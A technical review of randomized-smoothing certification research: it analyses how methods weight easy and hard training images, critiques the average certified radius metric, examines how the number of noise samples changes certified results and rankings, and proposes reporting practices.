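To see how the methods weight images during training, Sun and colleagues measured the gradient of the loss for each image, which determines how strongly that image changes the network in one training step. They averaged the gradient's length separately over easy and hard images, using networks trained at σ = 0.5 with each method except MACER.

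| Average gradient length | Gaussian | SmoothAdv | Consistency | SmoothMix | CAT-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy images | 10.10 | 5.60 | 14.99 | 11.72 | 30.45 |
| Hard images | 22.67 | 5.62 | 19.32 | 11.79 | 7.12 |
| Ratio of easy to hard | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 4.28 |

Under Gaussian training, a hard image has more than twice the influence of an easy one, because the network's loss on it is larger. All four newer methods shift influence toward easy images, but only CAT-RS gives easy images more influence than hard ones. SmoothAdv and SmoothMix give the two groups about equal influence, and Consistency still gives hard images more. Sun and colleagues' conclusion that the best methods prioritize easy images over hard ones is therefore true only of CAT-RS.

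The ratio also predicts ACR poorly. SmoothAdv has a higher ratio than Consistency but a lower ACR, and SmoothMix's ACR is within 0.02 of CAT-RS's even though its ratio is less than a quarter as large. The ratios also use averages per image, and about 69% of the test images are easy for the Gaussian network. If the measured images have a similar mix, easy images as a group already have about as much influence as hard ones under Gaussian training.

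### Building a method that neglects hard images

The constructed method starts from Gaussian training and adds three changes, each meant to favor easy images. On CIFAR-10 it works as follows.

1. Train with four noisy copies per image for the first 60 or 70 of 150 epochs, as in Gaussian training.
2. Estimate p_A for every training image from 100 noisy copies and permanently drop the images below a threshold, which is 0.5 at σ = 0.25 and 0.4 at the higher noise levels. This keeps 91%, 80% and 58% of the training set at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The number of training steps stays the same, so the network sees the remaining images more often.
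3. Every ten epochs, estimate each remaining image's radius from 16 noisy copies, and draw images with larger radii more often in the epochs that follow.
4. For each noisy copy that the network labels correctly, search for a nearby noise vector of the same length that makes the network fail, and train on that instead.

The resampling in step 3 is milder than it sounds. The weight of an image is

w = max(1, Φ⁻¹(bound) / Φ⁻¹(0.75)),

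where the bound is a lower bound on p_A with a failure probability of 0.1. If the network labels all 16 copies correctly, the bound is 0.1^(1/16) = 0.866 and the weight is about 1.64. With 15 correct copies the weight is about 1.13, and with 14 or fewer it is 1. So the easiest images appear at most 1.64 times as often as the hardest ones that remain.

Ordinary noise almost never fools the network on a very easy image, so step 4 searches for noise that does. At σ = 0.5, the search takes up to six small steps, each in the direction that most increases the loss, and rescales the noise to its original length after each one. It stops as soon as the network fails. It doesn't change noise that already fools the network, so it has little effect on hard images. Sun and colleagues keep the length fixed because two noise vectors of equal length have the same probability density under the Gaussian.

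This search is similar to SmoothAdv, an older method. Six steps of 0.25 move the noise by at most about 1.5, which is small compared with its typical length of about 28 on a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5. Moving the noise by some vector changes the network's input in exactly the same way as moving the image by that vector. SmoothAdv moves the image, using one perturbation for all its noisy copies, whereas the constructed method finds a separate perturbation for each copy. Step 4 is therefore a form of adversarial training, and it would be reasonable to expect larger radii from it even without considering the difference between easy and hard images.

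### A record ACR, and how firm it is

The constructed method has the highest ACR at all three noise levels on CIFAR-10. The last column below averages the three runs that Sun and colleagues made with it:

| σ | Gaussian | CAT-RS | Constructed, main table | Constructed, mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.486 | 0.562 | 0.564 | 0.5613 ± 0.0022 |
| 0.5 | 0.562 | 0.757 | 0.760 | 0.7587 ± 0.0011 |
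| 1.0 | 0.534 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.8434 ± 0.0003 |

At σ = 0.25, the mean is slightly below the CAT-RS score, so the record depends on which run is reported. At σ = 0.5, the lead is 0.002, and the table has only one CAT-RS network, whose score would also vary between runs. Only the lead at σ = 1.0 is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

A tie with CAT-RS is enough for the critique, because Sun and colleagues want to show that a method designed to favor easy images can reproduce several years of progress in ACR. The method does this on CIFAR-10.

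The version used on ImageNet is simpler and skips the resampling. Before training starts, a Gaussian-trained network picks the images to drop, using 50 noisy copies of each. The thresholds are only 0.2 or 0.1, so the network drops only images it almost always gets wrong. This version recovers 85% to 96% of the gain in ACR over Gaussian training but does not set a record.

### Which change costs accuracy

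The name "hard" suggests that a network trained without hard images will do worse on hard test images. The ablation, in which Sun and colleagues trained networks with only some of the three changes, allows a check. These are the results at σ = 0.5:

| Training | ACR | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, ablation | 0.525 | 65.7% | 54.9% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 8.3% |
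| Gaussian, main table | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| Drop hard images | 0.627 | 68.4% | 59.4% | 49.5% | 29.0% | 13.0% |
| Resample | 0.662 | 68.1% | 59.7% | 50.3% | 31.7% | 16.2% |
| Drop and resample | 0.672 | 68.5% | 60.1% | 51.0% | 32.4% | 16.7% |
| Noise search | 0.701 | 63.4% | 56.2% | 49.1% | 34.5% | 22.1% |
| Resample and noise search | 0.741 | 56.1% | 52.1% | 47.3% | 38.6% | 29.1% |
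| All three | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

Dropping hard training images raises certified accuracy at every radius compared with the Gaussian network in the ablation, by 2.7 points at r = 0 and about 7 points at r = 1.0. That baseline is weaker than the Gaussian network in the main table, although the two are identical at the other noise levels. Compared with the stronger baseline, dropping hard images lowers certified accuracy by 0.3 points at r = 0, which is within the variation between runs, and raises it at every other radius.

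Combining dropping and resampling works even better. It gives higher certified accuracy at radii 0.25 and 0.5 than any method in the main table at this noise level, and it matches Gaussian training at r = 0. More than half of the total ACR gain over the main-table baseline comes from concentrating on easy training images, with almost no downside.

The loss at r = 0 comes mostly from the noise search, which on its own lowers certified accuracy there by 5.3 points from the main-table baseline. When resampling and the noise search are already used, dropping hard images recovers some of the loss, raising certified accuracy at r = 0 from 56.1% to 59.3%. It also raises accuracy at σ = 0.25 (from 75.0% to 76.6%) and at σ = 1.0 (from 39.7% to 42.0%).

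The threshold for dropping images also makes little difference. When Sun and colleagues varied it from 0.3 to 0.8 at σ = 0.5, with the other changes in place, certified accuracy at r = 0 stayed between 59.2% and 60.0%. It did not fall even when they stopped training the network on every image with a p_A below 0.8.

What a network learns from hard training images may not help it with hard test images, which are different images. Some images may be so unclear under heavy noise that training on them mainly teaches the network to memorize their labels. The remaining images also get extra training because the number of steps is fixed. The ablation doesn't separate these explanations.

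An exception is σ = 1.0, where the constructed method drops 42% of the training set. Dropping hard images alone then lowers certified accuracy from 51.5% to 46.8% at r = 0 and from 44.1% to 42.1% at r = 0.25, but raises it from r = 0.5 onward. So neglecting hard training images can harm the network when there are enough of them. But the ablation doesn't support the general inference that, because a method ignores hard training images and has a high ACR, a high ACR comes at the expense of hard test images.

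### Did ACR cause the trade-off?

Sun and colleagues say that the problem has introduced a strong selection bias into algorithm development. Comparing trained networks isn't enough to establish this causal claim, because methods that certify large radii might lose accuracy at small ones whatever metric researchers use.

SmoothAdv is evidence for this alternative. Salman and colleagues published it in 2019, before Zhai and colleagues introduced ACR, and judged it by certified accuracy at each radius. It already had the same trade-off, which they controlled through the attack limit. Sun and colleagues found that at σ = 0.25, SmoothAdv scores 7.9 points lower than Gaussian training at r = 0, the largest drop of any method they compared at that noise level.

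The SmoothAdv network with only 50% certified accuracy at r = 0 and σ = 0.5 isn't evidence here, because Zhai and colleagues selected it by its ACR.

The clearest evidence in the critique that choosing by ACR matters is a test of how many steps the noise search should take. The results at σ = 0.5 are:

| Maximum steps | ACR | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.719 | 66.2% | 51.5% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
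| 4 | 0.752 | 62.0% | 50.9% | 38.6% | 19.7% |
| 6 | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |
| 8 | 0.748 | 57.0% | 48.0% | 38.7% | 23.6% |
| 10 | 0.732 | 54.1% | 45.9% | 37.8% | 24.6% |

A researcher who maximizes ACR chooses six steps. One who cares about perturbations of size 0.5 chooses two, and one who cares about size 1.75 chooses ten. Going from four steps to six raises ACR by 0.008, about one standard error on 10,000 test images, and lowers certified accuracy at r = 0 by 2.7 points.

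So ACR probably didn't create the trade-off, but tuning for ACR can affect where a method ends up on it. To show how much ACR changed the field, someone would have to retune the published methods for another target and see whether their ranking changes. Methods that researchers abandoned because of a low ACR would matter too, but they are rarely published.

### The constructed method under a different measure

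If the constructed method looks good because of ACR, a better measure should rank it lower. Sun and colleagues' recommendations include letting each method use its best σ at each radius. The best-σ-per-radius rows below are calculated from their CIFAR-10 results at the three noise levels.

| Radius r | Gaussian | Best of the five earlier methods | Constructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.3% | 78.7% (MACER) | 76.6% |
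| 0.25 | 66.7% | 68.3% (MACER) | 69.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 58.8% (CAT-RS) | 59.3% |
| 0.75 | 34.0% | 48.2% (CAT-RS) | 48.3% |
| 1.0 | 23.8% | 38.5% (CAT-RS) | 38.9% |
| 1.25 | 18.2% | 32.7% (CAT-RS) | 34.1% |
| 1.5 | 13.1% | 27.1% (CAT-RS) | 29.0% |
| 1.75 | 9.2% | 22.0% (CAT-RS) | 23.1% |
| 2.0 | 6.0% | 19.3% (CAT-RS) | 20.6% |
| 2.25 | 3.8% | 16.8% (CAT-RS) | 18.3% |
| 2.5 | 2.3% | 14.2% (CAT-RS) | 16.1% |

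The constructed method leads at every radius from 0.25 up. Using the means of its three runs instead reduces its leads at 0.25 and 0.5 to 0.3 and 0.1 points and eliminates the one at 0.75, but it stays ahead by 0.6 to 1.9 points from r = 1.0 onward. At σ = 0.25, it is also ahead of CAT-RS throughout the distribution of p_A, the critique's other proposal.

The two measures also rank most of the other methods the same way. At σ = 0.25, ranking all seven by ACR gives the same order as ranking them by certified accuracy at r = 0.5. The certified accuracy ranking differs at smaller radii. At r = 0.25, MACER rises from sixth place to second, and SmoothAdv falls behind Gaussian training.

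The evidence better supports the explanation that the constructed method is good than the explanation that the row shares ACR's bias. Whether an image is hard depends on σ. An image with a p_A of 0.4 at σ = 1.0 is hard at that noise level, but it may well have a p_A above 0.5 at σ = 0.25. A user who only needs small radii would choose the lower noise level, so what training at σ = 1.0 did to that image would not affect them. When every method can use its best σ, Gaussian training leads only below a radius of about 0.15, estimated by linear interpolation between the first two rows.

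The earlier methods also lose less accuracy at small radii than extra noise does in obtaining large radii. CAT-RS at σ = 0.25 has 76.3%, 68.1%, 58.8% and 48.2% certified accuracy at radii 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, compared with 68.7%, 57.6%, 45.7% and 34.0% for Gaussian training at σ = 0.5. CAT-RS at σ = 0.5 also beats Gaussian training at σ = 1.0 by more than 10 points at every tabulated radius up to 1.75. Someone who switched from Gaussian training to CAT-RS could therefore lower σ and gain certified accuracy at both small and moderate radii.

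Sun and colleagues concede much of this. They write that their own changes and the earlier methods raise certified accuracy at large radii, and that the field has made real progress. They still want metrics that treat images more uniformly and methods that do well across many radii.

Gaussian training's remaining advantage, at r = 0, may also be partly due to how long the other networks trained. Zhai and colleagues trained a MACER network for 440 epochs at σ = 0.25. Its certified accuracy at r = 0 is 81%, level with the stronger Gaussian baseline. At r = 0.25 it is 71%, compared with 66.7% for the baseline and 69.1% for the constructed method. At r = 0.75 it is 43%, about 5 points below the constructed method and about 11 points above Gaussian training at the same noise level.

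## Comparing models certified with different numbers of noise samples

All the CIFAR-10 averages in Sun and colleagues' comparison use N = 100,000 noisy copies per image. Other papers use fewer copies to save time. Changing N changes the certified radii, their average, and sometimes the ranking of two models, even though each network and its true p_A stay the same.

### What a smaller N removes

A smaller N lowers the radius ceiling. It also raises the share of matching copies that CERTIFY needs before it returns any radius at all, because the lower bound on p_A has to exceed one half. With α = 0.001 the limits are:

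| N | Highest bound on p_A | Radius ceiling | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 | Matching copies needed for any radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ | 0.75 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ | 1.23 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ | 1.60 | 51.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.8σ | 1.91 | 50.5% |

With fewer noisy copies, images with a p_A only slightly above 0.5 are certified less often, and images with a p_A near 1 get smaller radii. An image with a p_A of 0.6 almost always gets a certificate from 1,000 copies, but only about one time in eight from 100. At σ = 0.5, an image that the base classifier never gets wrong gets a radius of 1.91 from 100,000 copies and 0.75 from 100.

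Comparisons in the columns just below the ceiling are unreliable when two papers use different numbers of noisy copies. For example, certifying r = 0.75 at σ = 0.25 requires a lower bound on p_A of at least 0.99865. CERTIFY can tolerate about 100 misses with 100,000 copies, but only three with 10,000. An image with a p_A of 0.9993 is therefore certified at this radius nearly every time with 100,000 copies and about 8% of the time with 10,000. Both ceilings are above 0.75, so neither table has a zero in that column to warn the reader.

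### One network, several averages

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) certified one ImageNet network at σ = 0.5 using several numbers of noise samples per image (*Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*). Its ACR was 0.752 with 22,200 samples and 0.831 with 144,400, a difference of 0.079. Among the methods Sun and colleagues tested on ImageNet at this noise level, the four other than Gaussian training differ in ACR by at most 0.024.

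Certified accuracy stayed at 54.8%, 50.2% and 43.4% at radii 0, 0.5 and 1.0, and rose only from 32.6% to 33.4% at 1.5. The increase in ACR comes from radii above 1.5. Using more noise samples raises the largest certifiable radius from 1.71 to 1.95, and about a third of the images have radii near this maximum. Increasing those radii by 0.24 adds about 0.08 to the average, which accounts for the whole gain.

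Even the average number of copies per image isn't enough for a fair comparison, because it also matters which images get them. Chen and colleagues propose a method that uses a small first batch on each image to estimate p_A roughly, then picks the smallest sample size that should reduce the radius by at most a chosen amount, such as 0.05, compared with the full sample size. Hard images get few further copies or none, and images with p_A near 1 get the most.

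On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, with about 26,000 copies per image on average, this raised ACR from 0.917 to 0.958. Certified accuracy at r = 1.0 fell from 32.6% to 31.8%, but at r = 3.5 it rose from zero to 13.4%, because the largest radius that can be certified with 26,000 copies for every image is just under 3.5. The final count includes the first batch, which helped to choose the sample size, so the usual guarantee no longer holds exactly. The error is probably small because the first batch is small, but Cohen and colleagues avoided this kind of problem by drawing a separate batch to choose the label.

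### Rankings that reverse

A smaller N can change how models rank by ACR, because it doesn't shrink every model's ACR by the same proportion. Sun and colleagues give an example with two balanced classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One classifier gives every image the same label, and the other labels every image correctly with a p_A of 0.9.

| N | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, p_A = 0.9 on every image |
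|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The constant classifier's average is half the ceiling, which grows without limit as N grows. The useful classifier's average cannot exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. At N = 50 it is far below that, because 45 matches out of 50 give a lower bound of only 0.707 on the match probability, and the constant classifier has the higher average. Doubling N to 100 tightens the bound enough to give the useful classifier the higher average. Doubling again to 200 helps the useful classifier less, so the constant classifier's average is higher again, and it stays higher for every larger N.

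The figures for the useful classifier are for runs in which exactly 90% of the copies get the right label. Real counts vary, which raises this classifier's average slightly, to about 0.56, 0.77 and 0.915. The last reversal then happens a little after N = 200. The example still works, but the leads are small.

The ACR ranking of real networks can also change with the number of noise samples. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) reports the ACR of Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks with 25 to 10,000 samples per image. With 50 samples, the σ = 0.5 network has an ACR of 0.206 and the σ = 1.0 network has 0.202. The σ = 1.0 network is ahead with 100 samples, by 0.284 to 0.276, and with 10,000, by 0.513 to 0.501. These gaps are well within the sampling error of the 500 test images, so they only show that close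 rankings are unstable.

At σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues' constructed method leads CAT-RS by only 0.003 with N = 100,000 noise samples. With N = 100, CAT-RS would lead by about the same margin, according to a rough estimate from the two published curves. At σ = 1.0, the constructed method would still lead with N = 100, but its lead would shrink from 0.029 to a little under 0.01, because most of the original lead comes from radii too large to certify with 100 samples.

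### What a hundredfold cut costs

Seferis and colleagues also derived a formula for the loss. On average, they approximate the lower bound on p_A as

p_A − z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/N),

where z is a normal quantile, 3.29 for α = 0.001. They insert this into the radius formula, replace Φ⁻¹ with an algebraic approximation, and compare the result with the radius that infinitely many copies would give. If every image has a p_A above 0.8, the share of the average radius that remains is about

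1 − 1.64z/√N.

If p_A is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the factor 1.64 becomes 2. The noise level cancels out in both versions, so cutting N from 100,000 to 1,000 should leave 81% to 84% of the average radius. The "100×" in the title refers to this cut in N.

Measurements on the CIFAR-10 networks roughly agree with the formula. Going from 10,000 copies to 1,000 left 81% to 87% of the ACR, depending on σ, compared with the 88% that the formula predicts with 1.64. Going down to 100 left 51% to 55%, compared with a predicted 49%. The last column of the ImageNet table is probably mislabeled. It is headed 10,000, but its averages (0.477, 0.734 and 0.875) almost exactly match those that Sun and colleagues report for N = 100,000. If the column is for 100,000 copies, going down to 100 left 44% to 49% of the ACR.

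*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis et al., 2025) loosened the assumptions, so the formula requires only that nearly all images have a p_A above 0.7, however those values are distributed. The same ratio does not hold for every individual image, although the paper states that it does. When N falls from 100,000 to 100, an image with a p_A of 0.7 typically keeps about a fifth of its radius, one with 0.9 keeps about 60%, and one at the ceiling keeps 39%. These differences partly cancel, so the ratio is about right for the average.

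At σ = 0.5, 31% of CIFAR-10 test images don't meet the assumption, because their p_A is below 0.5 under Gaussian training. This causes little error in the formula for the average, since those images have a radius of zero whatever N is.

Certified accuracy is harder to predict. The 2024 theorem assumes that p_A is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and bounds the loss at any radius by z/√N. That is 33 percentage points at N = 100, 10 at N = 1,000 and 1 at N = 100,000. For the Gaussian network at σ = 0.5, the actual loss at r = 0 with 100 copies would be about 9 points, so the bound is loose there. The bound can fail just above the ceiling. At r = 1.0, the constructed method certifies 38.9% of images with 100,000 copies and none with 100, so the loss is 38.9 points, which exceeds the bound of 33. This happens because the method's p_A values are concentrated near 1 and the normal approximation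 doesn't account for the ceiling. The 2025 version bounds only the average loss over many thresholds, which is a safer claim.

The savings matter most for models that are slow to run. The 2025 experiments certify LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. They pair a fixed harmful request with an image and add noise to the image. A second language model labels each answer "harmful" or "harmless", so the usual theorem for classifiers applies. On four data-center GPUs, processing 100 noisy copies of the image took 2.8 seconds, and processing 1,000 took 38 seconds.

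With 100 copies, the average radius was about 60% of its value with 1,000 and half its value with 10,000. Certified accuracy was about 10% lower than with 1,000 copies and 15% lower than with 10,000. The largest radius that can be certified with 100 copies is 61% of the largest with 1,000 and 47% of the largest with 10,000, so the loss of average radius is about what one would expect if p_A is close to 1 for most prompts.

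### Stopping early at one radius

An evaluator who cares about only one radius can use fewer noisy copies without accepting smaller certificates. To certify an image at radius r, CERTIFY only has to establish that p_A is at least Φ(r/σ). At σ = 1 and r = 0.5, that threshold is 0.691. A few dozen copies are usually enough to show that a p_A of 0.99 is above the threshold or that a p_A of 0.3 is below it, and only images with p_A near the threshold need thousands.

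Checking the ordinary bound after every copy gives it many chances to be wrong. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) instead uses a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for each number of copies so far. The probability that any of these intervals misses p_A is at most α. Sampling stops as soon as the current interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold.

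One way to build such a sequence is to recompute the interval only at growing sample sizes and give each check a smaller share of α than the one before. The other way is to imagine a gambler who bets on whether each new copy will match. Each candidate value of p_A has its own game, which would be fair if that value were true. If the gambler multiplies the starting stake by 1/α in a game, the evaluator discards that game's candidate value.

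On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, the betting version needed 531 noisy copies per image on average to decide whether the radius reached 0.5. An earlier adaptive method, which tries a few fixed budgets in turn, needed 1,976. After Voráček retrained the network, the two methods needed 2,206 and 4,150, so the saving varies a lot between networks.

This method suits certified accuracy at a chosen r, which needs only a yes or no for each image, but it yields no usable average certified radius. An image with a true radius of 3 and one with a true radius of 0.6 both count as "yes at 0.5", and sampling stops before it can distinguish them. Voráček calls a comparison of whole curves "vacuous" here, because the method doesn't use noisy copies to improve the curve beyond the chosen radius.

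Voráček also proposes adding randomness to the Clopper–Pearson bound, which tightens the bound and softens the drop at the ceiling. The formula implies that an image whose N noisy copies all get the predicted class has a probability α of receiving a bound of 1, and therefore an infinite radius. This barely affects certified accuracy, but a single such image makes ACR infinite.

### Measuring p_A once and converting

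Sun and colleagues propose a different way to make results comparable across budgets. Researchers would measure p_A with a large N, such as 100,000, and publish, for every p, the share of test images whose p_A for the correct label is at least p. Anyone could then work out certified accuracy for a smaller N or another α without running the network. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues had similarly projected an ImageNet curve to other values of N by assuming that the label proportions would stay the same.

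Suppose a user with limited hardware wants the certified accuracy of a σ = 1 model at r = 0.5, with N = 100 and α = 0.01. The conversion goes as follows.

1. The required bound on p_A is Φ(0.5/1) = 0.691.
2. With 100 copies and α = 0.01, the smallest count that gives this bound is 81, so p_A must be about 0.81. Sun and colleagues find this value by binary search.
3. In the distribution for their constructed method, 31.6% of images have a p_A of at least 0.81. That is the expected certified accuracy, compared with 36.5% at N = 100,000 and α = 0.001.

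The reverse conversion estimates the distribution of p_A from a published curve. For p_A = 0.81, 100,000 noisy copies give a lower bound of about 0.806 and a radius of 0.86 at σ = 1. Interpolating between the constructed method's published certified accuracies at r = 0.75 (33.9%) and r = 1.0 (31.1%) gives an estimate that about 32.6% of inputs have a p_A of at least 0.81. This is one percentage point higher than the value from the actual distribution, which gives some idea of how accurate the shortcut is.

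Applying both conversions to four models shows that their ranking by certified accuracy can change with N, just as their ranking by ACR can. The last column is an estimate from the published rows.

| Model, σ = 1, r = 0.5 | N = 100,000, α = 0.001 | N = 100, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 36.5% | 26.8% |
| Consistency | 37.8% | 32.0% |
| CAT-RS | 37.2% | 32.8% |
| Constructed | 36.5% | 32.6% |

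With the large budget, Gaussian training and the constructed method tie, but with 100 noisy copies Gaussian training is almost 6 points behind. The smaller budget raises the p_A needed to certify an image at r = 0.5 from about 0.69 to 0.81, and fewer images exceed 0.81 with the Gaussian network than with the constructed method.

The conversion treats 0.81 as a sharp cutoff, although an image with a p_A of 0.78 gets at least 81 matches about 27% of the time and one with a p_A of 0.85 falls short about 10% of the time. These errors mostly cancel in the middle of the curve but not at the ceiling, because all 100 copies must match there. An image with a p_A of 0.99 meets that requirement 37% of the time. A better conversion averages the chance of reaching the required count over all images, which takes little extra work.

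The other weakness is that it can only predict results for fewer noisy copies, not more. With 100,000 copies, an image with a p_A of 0.999999 usually gives the same counts as one with a p_A of exactly 1, so the distribution can't show what could be certified with a million.

### Which models the distribution can rank

Sun and colleagues rank model A above model B if A has the larger share of images with p_A ≥ p for every p from 0.5 to 1. This ranking doesn't depend on the budget because, for any N and α, the chance that CERTIFY certifies an image at a given radius increases with p_A. A therefore has the higher expected certified accuracy at every radius and the higher expected ACR. (Images with p_A below 0.5 can be ignored because each has at most probability α of being certified.) In the two-class example, the useful classifier has the larger share up to p = 0.9 and the constant classifier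 has the larger share above that, so the rule doesn't rank them. This is consistent with their repeated changes in order.

Applied at the tabulated radii on CIFAR-10, the rule ranks only 9 of the 63 pairs of models that share a noise level. At σ = 0.25, CAT-RS beats Consistency and SmoothAdv, and the constructed method beats all three. At σ = 0.5, the only ranked pair is CAT-RS over SmoothMix. At σ = 1.0, CAT-RS beats SmoothMix and MACER, and the constructed method beats MACER. Gaussian training is in none of the ranked pairs, because it always has the largest share just above p = 0.5 but not at higher values of p. The rule therefore can't determine whether any method of the past several years improves on Gaussian training, the standard baseline.

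Some of the nine rankings also depend on small differences. Ranking the constructed method above CAT-RS at σ = 0.25 depends on a lead of 0.1 points at r = 0.75, which disappears in the mean of its three runs. Ignoring deficits of up to half a point would be more sensible and would raise the number of ranked pairs to 16, which is still only a quarter of the pairs.

The rule does not work across noise levels either. For Gaussian training, the share of images with a p_A of at least 0.841 is 66.7% at σ = 0.25, 45.7% at σ = 0.5 and 23.8% at σ = 1.0, and the order is the same at the other values of p that can be checked from the tables. The rule would therefore always favor the σ = 0.25 network, which certifies nothing at r = 1.0. The same p_A gives a radius four times as large at σ = 1.0 as at σ = 0.25, but the distribution of p_A does not show this difference. For comparisons across σ, Sun and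 colleagues recommend the best-σ-per-radius row, which requires a fixed N and α.

At a fixed noise level, the distribution of p_A is the certified accuracy curve with its horizontal axis relabeled from r to p_A, so two models' distributions cross wherever their curves cross. Unlike the curve, the distribution can be used across sampling budgets. Someone who has to certify with 100 noisy copies can use it to choose among models that others certified with 100,000. But it leaves most pairs of models unranked, so it doesn't solve the problem that led Zhai and colleagues to introduce ACR.

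## Writing a results table, and checking someone else's

No single measure ranks every pair of models, so a paper has to include enough results for readers to work out which model to use, even if they care about a different radius or can run fewer noisy copies.

### The procedure

1. Before training, name the radius or range of radii that matters, based on what an attacker could do. Someone who picks the radius after seeing the results can pick one that favors the new method.
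2. Choose σ and all other settings on images outside the test set. The best of many test scores is partly luck.
3. Retune the baseline with the same search, including the same noise levels and the same number of noisy copies per training image. Otherwise the reported gain includes the extra tuning.
4. Certify every model with the same procedure, N, α and test images. All of these can change the results even if the network stays the same.
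5. Publish the whole certified accuracy curve for each σ, including the value at r = 0. Some readers will need a radius that the table leaves out.
6. Publish the distribution of p_A, measured with a large N. Readers with a smaller sampling budget can then estimate their own results.
7. Publish a file with one line per test image. Others can then compare their models with yours on the same images.
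8. Mark the entries in a row that come from different classifiers. Nobody can deploy them all at once as one classifier.
9. Train every model several times, including the baseline, and give the mean and the spread. A single run can win by chance.

The file in step 7 should list the number of matching copies as well as the radius, because anyone can use that count to recompute the radius for another α. It should also list the true and predicted labels, even for wrong predictions, so that readers can see which classes the model fails on and whether it gives nearly every image the same label.

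For step 9, suppose certified accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points across training runs, which is within the range Sun and colleagues found for their constructed method. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of 0.42 points, so a half-point lead is about one standard error. If each method's accuracy is averaged over three runs, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.24 points, and the same lead is about two standard errors.

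Part of a table in this format might look like this, using their CIFAR-10 results for 10,000 test images with N = 100,000 and α = 0.001. A dash marks a radius above the ceiling, because a zero there would look like a failure of the model.

| Classifier | σ | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, one run | 0.25 | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 32.4% | – |
| CAT-RS, one run | 0.25 | 76.3% | 68.1% | 58.8% | 48.2% | – |
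| Constructed, three runs | 0.25 | 76.4 ± 0.1% | 68.6 ± 0.3% | 58.9 ± 0.3% | 48.2 ± 0.1% | – |
| Gaussian, one run | 0.5 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 34.0% | 23.7% |
| CAT-RS, one run | 0.5 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 44.6% | 38.5% |
| Constructed, three runs | 0.5 | 59.0 ± 0.2% | 54.4 ± 0.3% | 49.4 ± 0.2% | 44.3 ± 0.1% | 39.1 ± 0.2% |

### Matching a claim to its evidence

The claim "better at radius r" needs a radius chosen in advance, a fairly chosen σ for each method, and a lead larger than the errors from the test set and from training. At r = 0.5, all three methods do best at σ = 0.25. The constructed method's lead of 8.9 points over Gaussian training is ample, but its lead of 0.1 points over CAT-RS is a tie. A user who expects attacks up to 0.5 needs only this column and the r = 0 column, which matters because Gaussian training is 4.9 points more accurate on unperturbed images.

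"Better at every radius" is a much stronger claim, and it should state the range of radii and whether both methods use the same σ. The constructed method fails this test against Gaussian training at r = 0. A claim to be best at some radius needs a statistical correction unless the author named the radius in advance, because one of many columns may show a lead by chance. A claim about every column doesn't need the correction, since a single failure refutes it.

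Whether a method is "better at most radii" depends on which radii the table includes. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev make this claim against Multiscale, the earlier method that also chooses σ for each image. Their tables support it, but on ImageNet their method is better at three of the five radii, and the exceptions are 0 and 2.0, the smallest and largest in the table. They also give their gains as relative percentages. The 17.1% gain on ImageNet at r = 1.0 is a rise from 41.0% to 48.0%, or 7 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 at r = 2.5, a rise from 2.34% to 3.14% would be a 34% gain, although it adds only 8 images in 1,000. Reporting gains in percentage points avoids making small improvements look large when accuracy is low.

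"Better on average" means only that one model has a larger mean certified radius at a given σ, N and α. An author who wants to claim more should explain why a user would weight radii the way the average does, or cap each radius at the largest perturbation that matters. In either case, the author should report accuracy at r = 0 beside the average.

### An audit: median radii in intrusion detection

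*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) certifies language models that classify network traffic as normal or as one of several kinds of attack. The model reads the measured features of a connection as text. Li adds noise only to features that a remote attacker can set, such as port numbers and packet sizes, and the certificate covers changes to those features only.

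Running a language model is slow, so Li uses N = 200, with α = 0.001. The lower bound on p_A can therefore be at most 0.001^(1/200) = 0.966. Φ⁻¹ of that is 1.826, so the radius can be at most 1.826σ. Qwen3 and LLaMA3 are open language models with 8 billion parameters, and HIKARI-2021 and CIC-IDS-2018 are collections of network traffic. Li reports the following median radii for two pairs of model and dataset.

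| σ | Radius ceiling | Median, Qwen3 on HIKARI | Median, LLaMA3 on CIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.456 | 0.456 | 0.456 |
| 0.5 | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.762 |
| 1.0 | 1.826 | 1.826 | 0.958 |

On HIKARI, the median equals the ceiling at every noise level. At least half of the connections therefore got the same label on all 200 noisy copies, and N, α and σ alone determine the median. The match to three decimals also confirms that Li used the stated N and α. On CIC, the median is below the ceiling at the two higher noise levels, so there it also depends on the model. At σ = 1.0, it corresponds to a lower bound of 0.83 on p_A.

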